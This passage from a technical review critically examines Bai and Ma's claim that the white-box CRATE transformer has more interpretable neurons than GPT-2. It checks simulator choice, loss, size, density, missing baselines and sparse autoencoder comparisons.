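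The description "much more steady" fits CRATE best at six layers, where GPT-2's variance is 9 to 16 times as large as CRATE's. At 12 layers, GPT-2's variance is only 1.3 to 2.6 times as large. CRATE's advantages in steadiness and average score both shrink in the biggest model.

Steadier scores aren't always better. About two thirds of GPT-2-6L's variance on top-and-random comes from its first layer, so it looks less steady largely because that layer scores much better than the rest. Without the first layer of both models, GPT-2's variance drops from 20.9 to 4.5 and CRATE's from 2.3 to 0.8. CRATE is still steadier, and this comparison is more favourable to its design, since what remains is mostly the difference between GPT-2's nearly unreadable middle layers and CRATE's usable ones.

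### How solid is the lead at 12 layers?

Among the 12-layer models, CRATE's average top-and-random score is 0.46 points higher than GPT-2's, while the layers of each model typically differ from that model's average by about three points. On the Anthropic-style score, CRATE leads by 0.23 points, and the layers typically differ from the average by four to five. CRATE's lead is about as large as the variation between layers only on the random-only score, where it is 2.45 points.

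You can roughly test CRATE's lead by treating each model's eleven layers as independent samples. The standard error of the lead is then about 1.4 points on top-and-random, 1.0 on random-only and 2.1 on the Anthropic-style score. Random-only is the only metric on which the lead is more than twice its standard error. But layers aren't random samples. If both models score high in their first layer, that shared pattern adds to the spread of scores without making the lead any less certain. Comparing the models layer by layer would remove this extra spread.

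The evidence for a lead looks stronger when the number of neurons is taken into account. If single-neuron errors are independent and have the standard deviation of 20 points assumed earlier, the standard error of the lead over eleven layers is only about 0.15. The top-and-random lead of 0.46 would then be real for these two trained models and this sample of text, but the Anthropic-style lead of 0.23 would be doubtful.

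That calculation leaves out everything that affects all the neurons of a model together. Bai and Ma report one trained model per architecture and size, so we can't tell from the table how much the average would change if they trained the same design again from a different random start. They also use one sample of text for each layer. Either source of error could easily be larger than half a point. CRATE-12L and GPT-2-12L are therefore best read as about equal on top-and-random and the Anthropic-style score. The difference on random-only is more likely to be real, but it may not come from the white-box design.

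### A larger simulator narrows the gap in small models

Bai and Ma used the 7B simulator to keep costs down, but they also report top-and-random scores from the 70B simulator for the models with up to six layers. They say that the change doesn't affect their essential conclusions. This is right at six layers, where CRATE's lead over the first five layers is 2.7 points with the 70B simulator and 2.6 with the 7B one.

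CRATE's lead at two layers almost disappears with the large simulator. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer and the small simulator, CRATE-2L averages 7.75 and GPT-2-2L 4.35. With the large simulator, the averages are 7.25 and 7.10, and GPT-2's second layer scores higher than CRATE's. At three layers, CRATE's lead falls from 4.6 points to 1.6. At one layer, GPT-2's lead grows from 5.1 points to 7.0.

The larger simulator raises GPT-2's score substantially at one, two and three layers. It also raises CRATE's score at one layer, but lowers it slightly at two and three. This is possibly because explanations of GPT-2's neurons are harder to apply, so a weak simulator uses them less well. That would still favour CRATE, since an explanation that a small model can use is probably simpler. But it would also mean that the main table overstates how much less explainable structure the small GPT-2 models have.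 Bai and Ma didn't run the larger simulator at 12 layers, where the top-and-random lead is already only half a point.

The choice of explainer matters less. Replacing Mistral-7B-instruct with GPT-3.5 changes the layer scores of the small models by 0.4 points or less, except in the second layer of GPT-2-3L, where the top-and-random score rises from 0.8 to 3.1.

### Two example neurons

Bai and Ma's appendix lists some neurons with their explanations and scores, including neuron 288 in the first layer of CRATE-3L. This neuron's top excerpts come from biomedical papers, and it fires most strongly at the start of the words "overexpressed" and "overexpression". Mistral's explanation is that the neuron responds to information about the regulation of mRNA expression and its role in carbohydrate metabolism, with a focus on colorectal cancer cells. The explanation gets the subject roughly right, but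 some of its details are too specific, and it doesn't mention overexpression, which matters most. It scores 44.5 on top-and-random and 28.1 on the Anthropic-style metric.

The GPT-2 example is neuron 289 in the third layer of GPT-2-3L. Its top excerpts are full of statistics, and it fires most strongly on the first number inside a confidence interval, such as the 0 in "95% CI [0.50-0.98]". Mistral's explanation mentions genetic and statistical data, lists terms such as "population" and "risk association", and breaks off mid-sentence at "the main thing this neuron does is identify". The explanation scores −32.4 on top-and-random, so the predicted activations tended to be high where the real ones were low. The listed terms may be the reason, because the neuron doesn't fire on "population" or "risk association" in the excerpt shown. The Anthropic-style score is 6.5.

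A person could describe the top excerpts of this GPT-2 neuron in a few words ("the start of a confidence interval"), at least as easily as those of the CRATE neuron. The GPT-2 neuron's score is terrible partly because the explainer failed to find such a description. But the neuron also fires on unrelated things, such as line breaks in a text about aircraft, so even a good explanation of its top excerpts wouldn't have scored high on random text.

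The comparison is also uneven because the CRATE neuron is from the first layer and the GPT-2 neuron is from the third. In GPT-2-3L, the first layer scores 7.3 on average and the third only 2.6. Neither neuron is typical of its model. The CRATE neuron scores almost five times its model's average of 9.1, and the GPT-2 neuron scores 36 points below its model's average. According to the caption of the paper's opening figure, Bai and Ma looked for cases in which CRATE outperforms GPT-2, so the three pairs of neurons shown there aren't a random sample.

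### Does CRATE fire only on relevant tokens?

Bai and Ma attribute the scores to two properties of CRATE's neurons. The first is consistency, meaning that a neuron fires on the tokens that fit its explanation. They infer this from the top-and-random and Anthropic-style scores, because both rely heavily on a neuron's strongest excerpts. The second is specificity, meaning that a neuron does not fire on other tokens. They infer this from the random-only score, where CRATE's lead is larger than on the top-and-random score at every depth of two or more layers.

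The evidence that CRATE's neurons are more consistent than GPT-2's is decent up to six layers but very weak at twelve, where CRATE leads by 0.46 and 0.23 on the two relevant metrics. There is more support at twelve layers for CRATE's neurons being more specific, because it leads by 2.45 on the random-only score. But that score doesn't measure specificity directly, and other results make the inference less secure.

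CRATE's codes are denser than GPT-2's hidden activations at six and twelve layers, so the average CRATE neuron is active on more tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that CRATE's neurons rarely fire where they shouldn't. Both could be true if most of the extra activity is too weak to affect the correlation much, but Bai and Ma don't report how strong that activity is.

The example neuron raises the same doubt. In Bai and Ma's token-by-token shading for CRATE's neuron 288, the word "roles", in a random excerpt about science policy, is nearly as dark as "overexpression". They don't say whether the shading uses the same scale for every excerpt, so the activation on "roles" may be much weaker than it looks. If the scale is the same, the neuron fires strongly on text unrelated to gene expression, even though Bai and Ma chose it as an example.

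Rarely active neurons cause a further problem for random-only. Some neurons in GPT-2-12L never fire in their five random excerpts, so they have no score. Bai and Ma exclude them from the distribution of scores, and the average must leave them out too. GPT-2's score of 2.67 therefore covers only neurons that fire at least once in their 320 tokens of random text. Staying silent on random text is as specific as a neuron can be on that text, but the score doesn't count this in their favor. Counting the silent neurons as zeros would lower GPT-2's average, while scoring them on more text could raise or lower it.

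A direct test of specificity would use a large amount of text that doesn't fit each neuron's explanation and measure what share of the neuron's total activation falls on it. Neurons that stay silent on this text would get credit for doing so, and very weak activations would have little effect on the score. The test would also show whether CRATE leads on the random-only score because its neurons respond to fewer unrelated things, or only because they are active often enough for a short test to score them.

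## Checking other explanations for the score gap

CRATE differs from its GPT-2 counterpart in more than sparse coding. It also predicts text less well and has fewer parameters, and in the larger models more of its neurons are active at any one time. Each of these differences could raise its scores without making its neurons more meaningful. Bai and Ma's controls for prediction quality and size make those two explanations less likely but don't rule them out.

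The source file of a preprint version of the paper contains some further evidence, in draft tables and notes that Bai and Ma commented out, so they don't appear in the paper. Draft numbers can be wrong, but the losses and scores for the small models mostly match the published ones. The tables also include numbers on loss and density that the paper shows only in charts.

### Weaker prediction

A weak model may rely mostly on simple patterns, such as which word it has just read, and a neuron that responds to one word is easy to explain. CRATE's higher scores could therefore be a by-product of its higher loss. To test this, Bai and Ma took two checkpoints of CRATE-12L (copies saved at different points in training) and scored the first eleven layers of each on top-and-random.

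| Layer | After 79 billion tokens (loss 2.38) | After 158 billion tokens (loss 2.29) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 | 13.6 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 8.2 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.7 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 5.4 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 5.0 | +0.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 7.2 | +0.5 |
| 7 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 5.1 | +0.5 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 3.6 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 5.5 | +0.3 |
| 11 | 8.0 | 9.4 | +1.4 |
| Average | 6.6 | 6.8 | +0.2 |

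The earlier checkpoint scores 0.2 points lower, but it should score higher if weaker prediction made neurons look more readable. Bai and Ma conclude that giving up performance doesn't necessarily improve the scores, and the table supports that cautious claim.

Comparing the two checkpoints doesn't support much more than this, because they are so similar. Their losses differ by 0.09 nats, while the gap between CRATE and GPT-2 is 0.23 to 0.35 nats in the small models. At six layers, that gap is 0.20 nats (2.36 against 2.16), according to one of the draft tables. The checkpoints' scores hardly differ either. Six layers improved, four got worse and one stayed the same, and the eleventh layer alone accounts for more than half of the net increase.

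The test also uses the model size and metric with the smallest score gap. CRATE-12L leads GPT-2-12L by 0.46 points on top-and-random. It leads by 2.45 points on random-only, but Bai and Ma report no random-only scores for the earlier checkpoint.

The paper's other evidence is that CRATE-2L predicts much better than CRATE-1L and also scores higher. But in the GPT-2 models, the score falls as prediction improves. From one layer to three, GPT-2's loss falls from 3.83 to 3.11, and its top-and-random score falls from 8.8 to 3.57. Neither comparison isolates the effect of loss, because the number of layers changes too.

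You can very roughly estimate the score gap at equal loss by interpolating linearly between GPT-2-1L, which has a loss of 3.83, and GPT-2-2L, which has a loss of 3.23. A GPT-2 with CRATE-3L's loss of 3.46 would score 6.0 on top-and-random, 4.6 on random-only and 11.7 on the Anthropic-style metric. CRATE-3L scores 9.1, 8.4 and 11.2. It would therefore lead by 3.1 and 3.8 points on the first two metrics, compared with its leads of 5.5 and 7.1 points over GPT-2-3L, and be slightly behind on the third. The difference in scores between one layer and two may have more to do with depth than with loss, so this isn't a real control, but loss could account for a good part of the gap in the small models.

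A proper test would score a GPT-2 checkpoint whose loss matches CRATE's final loss. Bai and Ma plot the density of GPT-2's activations at several stages of training, so they had earlier checkpoints. If GPT-2-12L at a loss of 2.29 still scored about 2.7 on random-only, CRATE's weaker prediction would be unlikely to explain its lead there. A partly trained GPT-2 may differ from a fully trained one in other ways, so it would help to also score a smaller GPT-2 with the same final loss.

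### Fewer parameters

CRATE-12L has 81.2 million parameters and GPT-2-6L has 81.1 million. Bai and Ma use this pair to argue that size doesn't explain the scores, since CRATE-12L still leads on all three metrics. The match is even closer than they suggest, because the two models also have the same number of weights outside the embeddings. Their results include two more pairs of nearly equal size, which they don't discuss.

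| Pair (CRATE / GPT-2) | Parameters, millions | Top-and-random | Random-only | Anthropic-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-2L / GPT-2-1L | 6.64 / 6.64 | 8.05 / 8.8 | 6.95 / 8.9 | 11.35 / 14.2 |
| CRATE-3L / GPT-2-2L | 6.74 / 6.83 | 9.1 / 4.2 | 8.43 / 1.95 | 11.23 / 10.2 |
| CRATE-12L / GPT-2-6L | 81.2 / 81.1 | 6.8 / 5.4 | 5.12 / 3.14 | 8.88 / 8.52 |

In the smallest pair, GPT-2 scores higher than CRATE on every metric, probably because GPT-2-1L is unusual. It scores far above every other GPT-2 in the study on the random-only and Anthropic-style metrics. CRATE scores higher on every metric in the other two pairs, so a smaller parameter count is unlikely to be the main reason for its scores.

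Matching CRATE-12L with GPT-2-6L on parameter count leaves CRATE-12L with twice as many neurons (36,864 versus 18,432). If superposition is a major cause of polysemantic neurons, the extra neurons could let each one respond to fewer things, which could raise the model's scores without any sparse coding. Models of equal depth have equal numbers of neurons but different numbers of parameters, so no pair in the study matches on both.

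CRATE-12L and GPT-2-6L also differ in how well they predict text. If we use GPT-2-6L's draft loss of 2.16, CRATE-12L's perplexity is 14% higher, even though it has twice as many layers and trained on 60% more text. CRATE therefore seems to be worse at prediction even for its size, so controlling for parameter count here doesn't rule out weaker prediction as an explanation for the score gap.

Bai and Ma also argue that interpretability doesn't consistently rise or fall as the models grow from one layer to twelve, while the parameter count always rises. That is true of the scores, but depth, width and training length change along with the parameter count, and these changes could easily hide an effect of size.

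### More active neurons

The average neuron in CRATE-6L is active far more often than the average neuron in GPT-2-6L. The draft tables list a "sparsity" percentage for each layer, presumably the share of inactive neurons. Subtracting this percentage from 100% and averaging over layers gives the density, or share of active neurons.

| Layers | Active in CRATE | Active in GPT-2 | CRATE's lead on random-only |
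|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 45% | −4.1 |
| 2 | 34% | 37% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 38% | 36% | 7.1 |
| 6 | 32% | 11% | 3.2 |

In the six-layer models, about 970 of CRATE's 3,072 neurons per layer are active on an average token, compared with about 340 in GPT-2. The published charts show that CRATE's activations are also denser at twelve layers.

Bai and Ma reply that GPT-2 has a dense residual stream around its sparse hidden layer. This is a good answer to doubts that CRATE is a sparse model, although even CRATE converts its code back into 768 numbers, which are generally not sparse, before the next layer. However, the reply does not explain the score gap, because the score compares the simulator's predictions with the hidden activations in both models and does not use GPT-2's residual stream.

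Density can affect a correlation even if the explanations are equally good. Suppose a neuron is either on or off for each of 320 tokens, and the simulator correctly predicts every token on which the neuron is on but wrongly predicts that it is on for four others. The correlation is 0.97 if the neuron is on for 100 tokens, 0.94 if it is on for 35 (about GPT-2-6L's average density), and 0.44 if it is on for only one. In this example, the difference between the two models' average densities therefore matters little, but a neuron that is very rarely on scores much lower.

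Neurons that rarely activate often have no random-only score. If activations on different tokens are independent, a neuron that is active on 0.1% of tokens has a probability of 0.999³²⁰, or about 0.73, of being inactive on all 320 tokens. Real activations cluster in particular texts, which makes this even more likely. The average excludes these neurons, so random-only scores give little information about the most selective neurons, which could be the easiest to describe.

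In a note that they later commented out, Bai and Ma report a "non-trivial correlation" between sparsity and interpretability and suspect that OpenAI's scoring method favours denser activations. They add that the correlation holds only for the models with one to three layers and only for OpenAI's versions of the score. They found no strong correlation at six and twelve layers.

A bias toward denser models would fit the scores at some depths but not others. The denser model scores higher at one layer (GPT-2) and at six layers (CRATE). But at two and three layers the densities are almost equal, so density can't explain CRATE's leads on random-only, which are largest there. Within the six-layer models, layers with more inactive neurons tend to have lower top-and-random scores in GPT-2 (a correlation of −0.76) and higher ones in CRATE (0.66). Neither correlation is reliable, because each is based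 on only six layers and dominated by the first.

At twelve layers, density remains a serious alternative explanation, because CRATE is denser there and clearly leads only on the random-only score. A researcher could test this without any new training by comparing CRATE and GPT-2 neurons that fire at similar rates, using enough text to score the ones that rarely fire. If CRATE's neurons still scored higher, density would not be the reason.

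### The choice of explainer and simulator

CRATE's lead also depends on which language model simulates the neurons. When LLaMA-2-70B replaces the 7B version, the lead in top-and-random scores nearly disappears at two layers (about 7.3 to 7.1), shrinks by two thirds at three, and holds at six. These changes look too large to be noise. If single-neuron scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as assumed earlier, the standard error of the two-layer lead is about 0.9 points, and that lead fell by more than three points.

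In a comment left in the source file, a reader of the draft asks Bai and Ma whether larger simulators make GPT-2 look better and CRATE worse. The reply is that the new six-layer results show this only in the last layer, and that "we simply can't afford 70B". CRATE's score falls from 5.7 to 0.7 in the last layer, and the published averages exclude that layer.

The result from the larger simulator should probably count for more. The score is meant to estimate how well an explanation lets someone predict a neuron's activity, and a person probably understands an explanation better than a 7B model does. By the larger simulator's scores, CRATE-2L has no meaningful lead on top-and-random. It may still have one on random-only, where its lead with the small simulator was larger, but Bai and Ma report no random-only scores from the 70B model, and no scores of any kind from it for the twelve-layer models.

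The check on explainers is even narrower. Replacing Mistral-7B-instruct with GPT-3.5 hardly changed the small models' scores, which shows that the two explainers are about equally useful here, but a much better one could still change the gap. Mistral's explanation of the GPT-2 example neuron lists "CI" among several other terms but doesn't identify confidence intervals as the pattern, so a better explanation was probably possible. All of these explainers and simulators date from 2023, and rescoring the same neurons with a newer model would be a simple way to test whether better explanations help GPT-2 more than CRATE.

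### The baselines that are missing

Even if CRATE's lead held up under all these checks, it would be hard to attribute to sparse coding, because CRATE also differs from GPT-2 in its attention, its matrices, its skip connection and how its neurons are computed. Separating the effects of these changes would require models that differ from CRATE or GPT-2 in only one of these respects, and the study doesn't include any.

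| Missing model | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 with ReLU | Whether the activation function raises the scores |
| GPT-2 with tied weights, so that each MLP's second matrix is the transpose of its first | Whether a shared matrix is enough |
| CRATE with one ISTA step | Whether the second step of sparse coding matters |
| CRATE with λ = 0 | Whether the explicit sparsity penalty matters |
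| CRATE with a skip connection around the ISTA block | Whether it matters that all information passes through the neurons |

Bai and Ma's GPT-2 baseline may well use ReLU already. They don't state its activation function, but they mention GPT-2 neurons whose sampled activations are all zero. OpenAI's original GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function that almost never outputs exactly zero, so all-zero samples would be very unlikely with it unless Bai and Ma rounded small values or cut them off. If their baseline doesn't use ReLU, part of the gap could come from the activation function, which takes one line of code to change. OpenAI had already raised interpretation scores by changing it.

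Tying GPT-2's MLP weights would be a useful test because it would also bring the two models closer in size. A GPT-2-12L with tied MLP matrices would have as many neurons as CRATE-12L and only a third more weights in its layers, whereas the standard GPT-2-12L has twice as many. If the tied model scored as high as CRATE, there would be little reason to credit the ISTA algorithm for the score gap.

Varying the number of ISTA steps is the most direct way to test whether sparse coding explains the gap, because a block with only one step is essentially an MLP with tied weights. If sparse coding makes neurons easier to interpret, the scores should rise from one step to two, and perhaps further with five or ten. If the scores stay flat, something else in the architecture must be causing the gap.

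Each design also needs several training runs from different random starts, since the study has only one per size. One run of CRATE-12L takes about 128 days on a single A5000 graphics card, while CRATE-3L needs roughly a fortieth of that computation, or about three days at the same efficiency. Repeating the small models is therefore more practical, and five runs of each would show whether leads of three to seven points are typical.

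### Replication

No independent group seems to have published a replication of the comparison. Hao Bai's April 2025 master's thesis at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has the same title as Bai and Ma's paper, but it isn't a separate test because it is by the same researcher. The scores therefore come from one set of trained models and one implementation of the scoring, which makes the lack of repeat runs more important.

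The closest recent work studies the neurons of standard transformers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that cause a model's behaviour on particular tasks, using gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to an answer. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to fit the subject), about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. On questions that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state. Changing the activations of these groups changed the model's output.

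This is consistent with the low interpretation scores of GPT-2's neurons, because a task can depend on a few neurons even if each also responds to unrelated things in other texts. But it suggests that standard neurons are more useful for understanding a model than average correlations below 0.10 would imply, so CRATE may have less of a problem to solve.

The method would also allow a comparison without an explainer or a simulator. Someone could run the same agreement test on CRATE-12L and GPT-2-12L and count the neurons needed to control the answer in each. CRATE would have the advantage if it needed fewer, as long as both models solved the task about equally well. Because CRATE has no path around its neurons, some of the neurons counted may only pass information along, and the count would have to separate these from the neurons that compute the answer.

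## Comparing with sparse autoencoder features from dense models

After looking at GPT-2's neurons, the usual next step is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them and study its features. This leaves GPT-2's perplexity unchanged, so a white-box model should be compared with these features as well as with GPT-2's neurons. Bai and Ma make this comparison for models with one to three layers and find that CRATE's neurons score higher than the SAE features on the two metrics with 64-token excerpts, but clearly lower on the Anthropic-style metric.

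### The autoencoders

Bai and Ma trained one SAE for each layer of the one-, two- and three-layer GPT-2 models, six in total, and did the same for CRATE. Each SAE takes the 512 neuron activations of its layer as input and has 16 times as many features, or 8,192. Its training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus the usual L1 penalty on absolute values, weighted by λ.

The implementation mainly followed Arthur Conmy, who, in his 2023 blog post *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, ranked width and resampling as the two most important parts of the recipe. Resampling, which periodically gives dead features new weights, seems to have worked here, since fewer than 1% of the features ended up dead.

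Bai and Ma used the same λ, 0.00016, for all the models, but that doesn't guarantee the same pressure towards sparsity. If one model's activations are half as large as another's, its squared error is a quarter as large but its penalty is half as large, so the penalty has more influence. They don't mention rescaling the activations, and CRATE's small step size could well make its activations smaller than GPT-2's.

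The SAEs are large compared with the models they explain. Each has about 8.4 million weights, while all of GPT-2-3L has 7.0 million parameters. Training one took four hours on an A100 graphics card, and Bai and Ma say a layer with 3,072 neurons takes a day. Twelve such layers would need only 12 days on one card, compared with about 128 days for CRATE-12L on a (slower) A5000, though Bai and Ma present the SAE training time as a drawback. Training SAEs is a bigger problem for large models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe the high cost of training a comprehensive set as a limit on research outside industry, and they released an open set for Google's Gemma 2 models.

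### The scores

The table gives averages over the six layers, so the three-layer models count for half of each figure.

| What the score covers | Top-and-random | Random-only | Anthropic-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's neurons | 4.7 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| SAE features from GPT-2 | 6.0 | 2.5 | about 16.7 |
| CRATE's neurons | 7.9 | 7.3 | 11.1 |
| SAE features from CRATE | 6.2 | not reported | 16.9 |

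CRATE's lead over GPT-2's features on top-and-random comes from the later layers. In the first layer of the three-layer models, both score 9.6. In the second and third layers, CRATE's neurons score 9.3 and 8.4, while GPT-2's features score 5.0 and 4.5. In the one-layer models, GPT-2's features score higher than CRATE's neurons, 5.4 to 3.9.

On the random-only score, the SAEs lower GPT-2's average slightly, entirely because GPT-2-1L falls from 8.9 to 2.9. The average over the other five layers rises from 1.6 to 2.4. CRATE's neurons still score highest in all six layers.

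These scores use the 7B simulator, and Bai and Ma don't report scores for SAE features with the 70B one. With the 70B simulator, CRATE's top-and-random lead over GPT-2's neurons nearly disappeared at two layers, so CRATE's lead over SAE features may also shrink.

### Why the metrics disagree

Bai and Ma attribute the features' low scores on long excerpts to their sparsity. The SAE activations are nearly 99% sparse, so a typical feature is active on about one token in 100, compared with about one in three for a typical neuron in the small CRATE models.

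In the 320 tokens of a random-only test, the feature would fire on about three and the CRATE neuron on about 107. If activations are either on or off, as in the earlier example, four false alarms by the simulator would lower the correlation to 0.97 for the neuron and 0.65 for the feature.

The Anthropic-style test removes most of this disadvantage. Of its 47 short excerpts, 42 come from the feature's strongest activations or from across its activation range, so the feature is active on at least an eighth of the roughly 326 tokens. With the same four mistakes, the correlation would be about 0.95. This is a fairer test of whether a rare feature has a clear meaning, but it includes little ordinary text where the feature should be inactive.

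One of Bai and Ma's examples shows how much the choice of excerpts matters. Feature 57 in the third layer of GPT-2-3L fires on dates such as "February 21, 2020" and "July 15, 2016". With short excerpts, the explainer describes it as responding to dates, specifically the month and day for a given year, which scores 25.4. With long excerpts, the explanation becomes "months or the word 'Bank' followed by a year", which scores 14.3. A person who saw the short excerpts would probably call it a date feature. CRATE's "overexpression" neuron scores higher on both metrics, although its explanation is worse.

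Neither the 64-token scores nor the Anthropic-style scores establish whether CRATE's neurons or SAE features are easier to understand. Detection accuracy would be a useful addition because it tests a judge on equal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts, no matter how rarely a feature fires.

### Reading the table of gains

Bai and Ma also ask how much an SAE improves on each model's own neurons. They report these changes:

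| | Top-and-random | Anthropic-style |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE, features minus neurons | −10.2 | +34.8 |
| GPT-2, features minus neurons | +6.5 | +38.1 |

The entries for CRATE are differences between scores summed over the six layers. Average scores couldn't differ by this much, because CRATE's features don't score above 21.7 in any layer. On top-and-random, for instance, the features' six scores add up to 37.1 and the neurons' to 47.3, a difference of −10.2. On average per layer, the SAE lowers CRATE's top-and-random score by 1.7 points and raises its Anthropic-style score by 5.8.

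GPT-2's +6.5 doesn't match the published layer scores, which give +8.2, or about 1.4 points per layer. The +38.1 is harder to check because the Anthropic-style scores of GPT-2's features appear only in a chart. If it is also a sum across layers, the features average 16.7, the figure in the table of scores above. An error as large as the one in the +6.5 would change that average by only 0.3 points.

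Bai and Ma infer from the smaller gains that CRATE has "more optimal representations" than GPT-2, since an SAE has less to improve if the neurons are already good. But the SAE features score almost the same whichever model they come from, about 6 on top-and-random and 17 on the Anthropic-style metric. The difference in gains is therefore nearly the same as the difference between the neurons' original scores, so it adds hardly any new evidence for CRATE's lead over GPT-2.

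The result reverses for the one-layer models on top-and-random, where GPT-2 has the better representation by Bai and Ma's criterion. The SAE raises CRATE-1L's score from 3.9 to 6.0 and lowers GPT-2-1L's from 8.8 to 5.4.

The gain on the Anthropic-style metric also counts against the idea that CRATE's code is close to the best available, at least by that metric. An SAE with 8,192 features could copy CRATE's 512 neurons and leave its other features unused, since the neurons are never negative and would pass through the SAE's ReLU unchanged. Training instead found other features, and their average score is about 50% higher than the neurons'.

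SAE features can score well even on a randomised transformer, so the similar final scores for the two models may come more from the SAE and the text than from either language model. Training SAEs on untrained copies of both models would show how much of the scores comes from the SAE and the text.

### Do only GPT-2's features get worse with depth?

Bai and Ma object that the Anthropic-style scores of GPT-2's features fall substantially from layer to layer, while CRATE's stay steady, and they see this as a problem for scaling SAEs. This compares features in one model with neurons in the other. When both sets of scores are for features, CRATE's fall as well:

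| SAE features from | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-1L | 17.9 | – | – |
| CRATE-2L | 21.7 | 12.4 | – |
| CRATE-3L | 19.3 | 18.4 | 11.6 |

The drop from first layer to last is about 40% in both of the deeper models. A white-box design evidently doesn't prevent it.

Depth may not be the cause, either. In CRATE-3L, the score barely changes between the first two layers and then falls sharply in the last one. The last-layer bias that Bai and Ma cite elsewhere could explain the drop. SAEs on the six- or twelve-layer models would help distinguish this bias from an effect of depth. Even the lowest score in the table, 11.6, is slightly above the average of 11.2 for CRATE-3L's own neurons.

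### How much the reconstruction loses

An SAE doesn't reproduce the activations exactly. To measure how much this matters, researchers splice it into the model, replacing the original activations with the reconstruction and running the rest of the model on it. The model's loss is then called the spliced loss.

Bai and Ma publish a "reconstruction loss" for each SAE. The name could refer to the squared error, but the values make more sense as spliced losses. Each is somewhat higher than the loss of the model it belongs to:

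| Model | Own loss | SAE in layer 1 | SAE in layer 2 | SAE in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-1L | 3.83 | 4.35 | – | – |
| GPT-2-2L | 3.23 | 3.50 | 3.45 | – |
| GPT-2-3L | 3.11 | 3.38 | 3.39 | 3.29 |
| CRATE-1L | 4.06 | 4.33 | – | – |
| CRATE-2L | 3.55 | 4.12 | 3.80 | – |
| CRATE-3L | 3.46 | 4.05 | 3.99 | 3.77 |

You can partly check this reading against the "recovery scores" published with it. Conmy's post defines loss recovered as

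(loss with zeros − spliced loss) ÷ (loss with zeros − own loss)

where "loss with zeros" is the loss after setting the layer's MLP to zero. That loss can't depend on which SAE you use. In the third layer of GPT-2-3L, the published figures imply a value of 5.5 for the SAE with 16 times as many features as neurons, 5.4 for one with four times as many, and 6.2 for one with the same number. These agree fairly well. For GPT-2-1L they imply 14.2, 11.9 and 25.8, so at least some of the numbers for that model must be wrong if the reading is right.

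On this reading, splicing one SAE into GPT-2-3L raises its loss by 0.18 to 0.28 nats, which increases perplexity by 20% to 32%. GPT-2-3L then predicts worse than GPT-2-2L does without an SAE. The recovery scores of 92% to 95% make the damage look smaller than it is. Conmy's post warns that zeroing the MLP is a very weak baseline, so even a small unrecovered share can be a large increase in loss.

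CRATE-3L has a loss of 3.46, higher than any of the three spliced versions of GPT-2-3L. But each spliced GPT-2 has SAE features in only one layer, while CRATE-3L has readable units in every layer. Bai and Ma don't report the loss with all three SAEs in place. If the increases simply added up, it would be 3.84, much worse than CRATE-3L's. The actual loss might be lower if the increases partly overlap, or higher if errors in early layers make those in later layers worse.

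Wider SAEs would narrow the gap. In GPT-2-3L, the spliced losses range from 3.58 to 3.63 when the SAE has as many features as the layer has neurons, and from 3.29 to 3.39 when it has 16 times as many. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 256 times as many features as neurons, so the comparison doesn't show the lowest loss that SAEs could reach.

The SAEs degrade the two- and three-layer CRATE models more than their GPT-2 counterparts. This may be due less to the quality of the code than to the missing skip connection, which means the next layer receives only the reconstruction.

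### Reading features without splicing them in

You can run the SAE alongside the model just to see which features fire, so GPT-2-3L keeps its loss of 3.11. CRATE has higher perplexity whenever it is used, whether or not anyone examines its neurons.

An SAE only partly explains a dense model's activations. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* compares the SAE's reconstruction with random vectors at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstruction changes the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, at every layer, and shrinkage doesn't account for the difference. The part the SAE misses is therefore not just harmless noise, and a behaviour you care about could depend on it.

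Interpretation scores measure how well an explanation predicts a feature's activations, so a set of features could score perfectly and still omit something important. A list of CRATE's neurons is complete, but it is only as useful as the explanations of those neurons, and the activations they predict have an average correlation of 0.11 or less with the true activations.

### Is steering CRATE really lossless?

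To steer a model, you change some of its internal activations and see how the output changes. Bai and Ma argue that SAEs make steering lossy, because the signal has to pass through an imperfect encoder and decoder, whereas CRATE can be steered "without loss".

The first half of this is true only if you replace the activations with the reconstruction. The standard fix is to add the error back. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a study of how consistently a few internal units account for a model's behaviour, does this for Gemma-2-2B. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes the SAE's error on the original input and holds it fixed, so the model with the SAEs spliced in gives exactly the same outputs as before. If you then change the features from f to f′, the new activation is

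W_d f′ + b_d + (x − W_d f − b_d) = x + W_d(f′ − f)

The reconstruction cancels out, leaving only the change you chose to make. Take the earlier activation (3, 4), with a "Korean text" feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a value of 4.5. The SAE reconstructs the activation as (2.7, 3.6), which leaves an error of (0.3, 0.4). Raising the feature by 5 and adding back the error gives (6, 8), the original activation plus 5 units of "Korean text".

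Setting the same feature to zero may not fully remove the concept, because the error of (0.3, 0.4) remains and points in the "Korean text" direction. The model may still receive a weak signal that the text is Korean. CRATE avoids this problem, but other neurons with similar directions may be active, so setting one neuron to zero may not remove the concept either.

Experiments on GPT-2 XL are consistent with this. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda started from steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to push its output towards a topic. A single SAE feature for anger worked better than an existing anger vector, but the SAE's reconstruction of a wedding vector worked slightly worse than the original.

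The lossless steering Bai and Ma describe is an advantage of neurons in general, not just CRATE's. You can set a GPT-2 neuron to any value just as exactly, without an SAE. CRATE would be distinctive if its neurons had more predictable effects on the output than GPT-2's, but Bai and Ma's few hand-picked examples don't test this.

### Newer autoencoders and transcoders

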